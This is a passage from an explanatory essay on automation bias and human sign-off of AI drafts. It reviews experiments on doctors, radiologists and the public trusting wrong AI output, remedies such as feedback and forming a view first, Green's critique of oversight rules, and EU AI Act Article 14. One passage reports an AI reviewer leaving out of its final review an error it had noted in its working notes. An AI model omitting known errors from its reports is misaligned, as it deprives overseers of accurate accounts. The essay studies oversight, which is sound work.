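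To apply the rule, the worker must know how often the model is wrong. Lijo calculates that a worker would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%. Few people check that many before they start to skim. The worker must also care about all 600 minutes, although other people usually lose most of them. If the signer would lose only 60 minutes, the threshold rises to 5/(60 − 10), or 10%, and a selfish signer would check nothing even if almost one draft in ten was wrong. Penalties for signers are meant to close the gap between the signer's loss and the total loss.

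### Doctors and AI-drafted messages

In 2025, Biro and colleagues published the experiment closest to ordinary sign-off. They asked 20 primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area to edit and send AI-drafted replies to messages from fictitious patients. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of the 18 drafts. One draft had a typo in the name of a medicine, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

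Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors, and between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that doctors missed 66.6% of the errors on average, so they caught about one-third. A reviewer with that detection rate would reduce the 55% in the example above only to about 42%. One doctor caught all four errors. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

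The estimate is rough because the study had only 20 doctors and four errors. Biro and colleagues also had no group that wrote replies without AI, so we don't know how many of the same mistakes the doctors would have made unaided. Some might well have given outdated vaccination advice, but it seems less likely that most would have missed a child's textbook signs of ketoacidosis if they had read the parent's message without an AI draft.

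Doctors may behave differently with real patients. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) covers 75 health professionals at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the AI drafts they received. Staff who ignore most drafts are not accepting them blindly, but the figure doesn't show whether they caught errors in the drafts they used.

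### Doctors and faulty diagnoses

Also in 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and could check them against conventional diagnostic resources. For half the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

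The doctors given partly faulty advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Three of the six cases had faulty advice, so if those errors did not affect scores on the other three, the loss on the faulty ones was about 28 points. The doctors did not have to use the advice, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of them in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

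Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists with varying experience 50 mammograms to rate, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestion was wrong, but still rated only 45.5% correctly, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

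### Confident people with wrong answers

Experiments with the general public are larger and let researchers vary more conditions. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments in which 1,372 people worked on logic puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others.

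Dolan (2026) reports in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* that people without the chatbot solved about 46% of the puzzles in the first experiment. People with it solved 71% when it was right and about 31% when it was wrong. Those who opened the chat followed correct advice more than 90% of the time and wrong advice about 80% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident, whether or not it was right.

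Relying on the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points when the chatbot was right and lowered it by 15 when the chatbot was wrong, so it improved accuracy on average as long as the chatbot was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/40). Current models are right far more often than that on most questions. Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026) accepts that deferring to AI can be rational on well-defined tasks where AI is more accurate than people. But someone who accepts the output for this reason has not checked it, and should not sign a statement that they have.

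A reviewer also has to be able to say "I can't confirm this". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this willingness, with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose a weak model that got nearly all of these questions wrong, though some leading models were often right on most of them.

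In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In a replication, the figures were 44% and 3%. A later experiment also asked about confidence, which more than doubled with access to AI, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. The drop in how often people declined was just as large when the advice appeared unprompted, as it does in many writing tools.

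In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied whether people learn from experience with an unreliable assistant. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they relied on the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

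This is discouraging for sign-off because most signers get little feedback. A doctor who sends outdated vaccination advice, for example, may never learn of the mistake. However, Jones and colleagues told participants not to look anything up when they first answered, and chose questions that people tend to get wrong. Experiments like this measure how well people judge an answer by thinking about it, whereas a lawyer with a database can look up the cited case.

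### When errors are rare

Psychologists knew that people overlook rare things long before anyone used chatbots. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered images for tools. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did, because people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

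Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found something similar in 2022 among 181 professional recruiters who assessed job applications with AI help. Recruiters with a more accurate system put in less effort and made less accurate assessments than those with a worse system. In the illustrative arithmetic, the better model still left slightly fewer errors after review, but Dell'Acqua's result suggests that a better model can sometimes leave more.

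Biro and colleagues likewise suggested that the doctors may have missed errors because most of the drafts were sound, which lowered their guard. But four of the 18 drafts were faulty, so errors were not rare. If doctors check less carefully when errors are rarer, those who see one faulty draft in a hundred may catch less than a third of them. A direct test would give one group of doctors the four faulty drafts in a set of 18 and another group the same four in a set of 400.

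Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than people alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a human reviewer to a stronger AI system lowered accuracy on average in these experiments. Because the comparison was with the better of the two, the overall result doesn't show that AI made people worse.

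The experiments predate current models, which outperform people on many more tasks. Human review may still be useful as models improve, though the result alone would suggest dropping it, because a person can do part of a task better than a model that does better overall. For example, a doctor may be worse than a model at diagnosis but be the only one who knows that the patient is confused about dates.

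### Where review works

Reviewers catch a much larger share of errors in some kinds of draft. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. This is a reduction of almost nine-tenths, compared with one-third in Biro's experiment. Doctors have usually heard the conversation themselves, so they can check the text against it. Speech-recognition errors also tend to produce words that make no sense in context, which gives the reviewer a cue. Newer systems that write a fluent summary of the visit provide fewer such cues, and omissions from these summaries remain hard to spot.

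British family doctors who use these newer systems report finding many errors. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 users, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documents, and 41% said they corrected nearly all of them. Another 16% said they corrected a tenth or fewer. The answers show that many of these doctors read the drafts, but they don't include errors the doctors missed.

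Companies that sell checking software publish some of the surveys that ask workers how often they skip checks. These companies gain from a high figure, and often do not explain how they chose respondents or what counted as a check. Skipping checks may be common, but these surveys are weak evidence of how common it is.

These studies differed in how much reviewers already knew and how easily they could check the draft against something else. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. This would explain why Biro's doctors did badly even though none of the errors was obscure. They had only the patient's message to compare each draft with, and had to supply the medical knowledge themselves.

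### Training and warnings

Training seems to help only partly. The doctors in the Pakistani trial had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Faulty advice still misled them, but the trial had no untrained group, so the results might have been even worse without the course. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviews older research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias, but neither training nor explicit instructions to verify the system's output eliminated it.

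In an aviation experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues published in 2000, teaching people about automation bias reduced the errors they made by following a wrong instruction. It did not reduce the errors they made when the automation failed to alert them to a problem. A reviewer trained this way may therefore become better at rejecting an invented citation but no better at noticing a missing safety feature.

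### Money, accountability and feedback

The best recent evidence on accountability pressure comes from experiments with small payments. In one of Marcoccia's experiments, participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining, so anyone who expected to be right less than half the time should have declined. In a follow-up with the same payments, participants received a reminder of the stakes before every question. Among those with access to AI, declined answers rose from 2% to 8% and correct answers from 11% to 16%. People without AI declined 41% of the time under the same stakes. The money made people a little more careful, and they asked the AI for advice less often, but most of the AI's influence remained.

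Shaw and Nave had more success when they combined a 20-cent bonus with immediate feedback, which raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but the results of Jones and colleagues suggest that the feedback accounted for much of the improvement.

Stakes of ten or twenty cents are a poor model of the risk of losing a licence. An older experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, also from 2000, came closer to professional accountability by making some participants answerable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and those participants showed less automation bias. This supports the deterrence argument for signatures, provided that signers expect someone to judge the accuracy of their work, whereas Cigna's doctors received scorecards on speed.

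Feedback is the harder condition to provide, because a lawyer may learn of a false citation months later or never. Planted errors can provide it immediately, as long as they are subtler than the absurd sentences the police software inserts.

### Forming a view first

A reviewer who decides what the answer should be before seeing the draft has something to compare it with. Green describes experiments in which people and an algorithm together got better results when the people were asked for a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. Shaw recommends the same habit to ordinary users.

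The method should be particularly useful for catching omissions. A doctor who reads the parent's message and writes "possible ketoacidosis, send to hospital" before opening the draft is very unlikely to miss that the draft leaves this out. The note takes ten seconds, so the doctor can still use the draft for the wording. The method is less practical for a 40-page report, where forming an independent view of every point would mean writing most of the report. It also won't expose a false quotation, because nobody can guess the exact words of a judgment in advance.

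### Explanations and source links

Asking the AI system to explain itself often makes people worse at catching its errors. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) summarises a study in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when its answer was incorrect. An explanation from the same model gives the reviewer more fluent text to read but doesn't provide independent evidence that the answer is right.

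A link to the relevant page of a source should work better because it makes verification faster. In Lijo's model, if 2% of drafts are faulty and links cut the average time needed to find an error from five minutes to one, the worker should spend about 2.5 minutes on each draft instead of 4.3. Only 0.17% of drafts would then go out faulty, instead of 0.85%. Links would therefore benefit both the worker and the client, whereas a more accurate AI would not.

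This is a prediction from a model, not a measured result, and it assumes that people open the links. References could make a draft look better supported, so reviewers might check it less, and a real source may not support the sentence that cites it. If a tool showed the cited passage beside the claim, reviewers could at least no longer say that opening the source takes too long.

### A second reviewer

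If two reviewers each catch half the errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 75%. If they miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing. Most errors that get past one careful reader are probably hard for the next one too, so the real figure should lie between 50% and 75%.

A second reviewer may also change what the first one does. In the aviation experiment on training by Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, two-person crews made as many automation-related errors as people working alone. The five lawyers who signed the Lexos filings did no better, because several assumed someone else had checked. A second reviewer is therefore most likely to help if each person has a separate task, such as checking the citations or the arithmetic, or if neither knows what the other has approved.

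### A second AI

AI reviewers have become useful checkers. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to frontier models and two commercial review tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. All the systems together found 93, because they tended to miss different ones. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

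*ProReviewer* (2026) reports a lower detection rate in a test on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. The best AI reviewer, which used a fairly small model, found 27% of the errors. It sometimes identified an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. This percentage is not directly comparable with Litvak's, because the models were weaker and the logical errors may have been harder to find.

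Litvak's results are better than those of Biro's doctors, although the tasks were very different. A system that found 71% of the errors would cut the chance of an error in the 40-citation brief from 55% to about 21%. The main gap in the evidence is that Litvak did not measure false alarms. If a tool raises 50 objections to find two real errors, the signer may start dismissing them all.

AI reviewers can also check a draft too little. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted business briefs against companies' filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, it checked more as the rate rose, in an all-or-nothing way. When they understated the rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than it did when given the true rate, and it let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. A user can easily fix this by telling the reviewer to check all nine.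 The patent lawyer in *In re Mitchell* made a different mistake by asking for a second opinion that may not have involved the sources at all.

### Green's case against human oversight rules

Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by a machine, others emphasised that officials could override the machine, and a few required "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches fail because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong, so they accept bad recommendations and override good ones. Agencies often buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes.

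Green's second objection is that the rules do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of human review makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt, and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to the employee who used it. In Detroit, police wrongfully arrested a man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work.

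Green also finds a contradiction in a Wisconsin court case. The state's Supreme Court let judges use a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score cannot improve sentencing if judges are not allowed to change a sentence because of it.

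One reply to Green is that much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested in the next two years, which a judge cannot look up. Checking should work better where the answer is already available, as it did for the speech-recognition notes. A lawyer, for example, can look up whether a case exists. Green also mentions child welfare staff in Pennsylvania who overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so people sometimes catch errors even in predictions.

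*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) takes a middle position and sets out four conditions for oversight to work. The overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, enough self-control to do the job, and the right intentions. Cigna's doctors were poor overseers by this test because they had the power to reverse any denial but no time to learn whether they should. Green's opponents could use these conditions to choose which oversight to defend.

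Green's argument about blame is harder to answer. Better reviewers would not excuse the people who bought a system that needed correcting so often. Green does not want algorithms to run without human oversight, but he wants agencies to justify each system publicly before adopting it, with empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. An organisation that relies on sign-off could produce such evidence by planting errors in its drafts and publishing the share that reviewers catch.

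### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European lawmakers took account of some of this research. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses.

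In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that awareness is enough, and the experiments on training and warnings support that doubt. They also object to placing the duty to enable awareness on the provider, the company that builds the system. Workload, incentives and staffing also contribute to automation bias, and the organisation using the system controls those. A separate article of the Act requires that organisation to choose competent overseers.

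Enforcement would also be difficult. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, a regulator needs to know what the right decision was, and Laux and Ruschemeier think this will often be difficult or impossible to establish. This is less of a problem for drafts whose facts can be checked, but Article 14 does not cover most of those because it applies only to high-risk systems, such as some used in education, asylum or criminal proceedings. It would not normally apply to tools used to draft a consulting report.

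*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) draws attention to the word "effectively" in Article 14 and argues that the article demands more than a person's presence in the process. It argues that someone who genuinely monitors a system and can intervene may protect people better than someone who approves every decision as a formality. That reading would count against signing in batches, as Cigna's doctors did.

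None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). For high-risk systems in products already covered by EU safety law, they now start on 2 August 2028, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

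Article 14 is more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separate verification avoids some of the problems of reviewers relying on each other. However, EU or national law can waive the requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate, so it might not have protected the man in Detroit.
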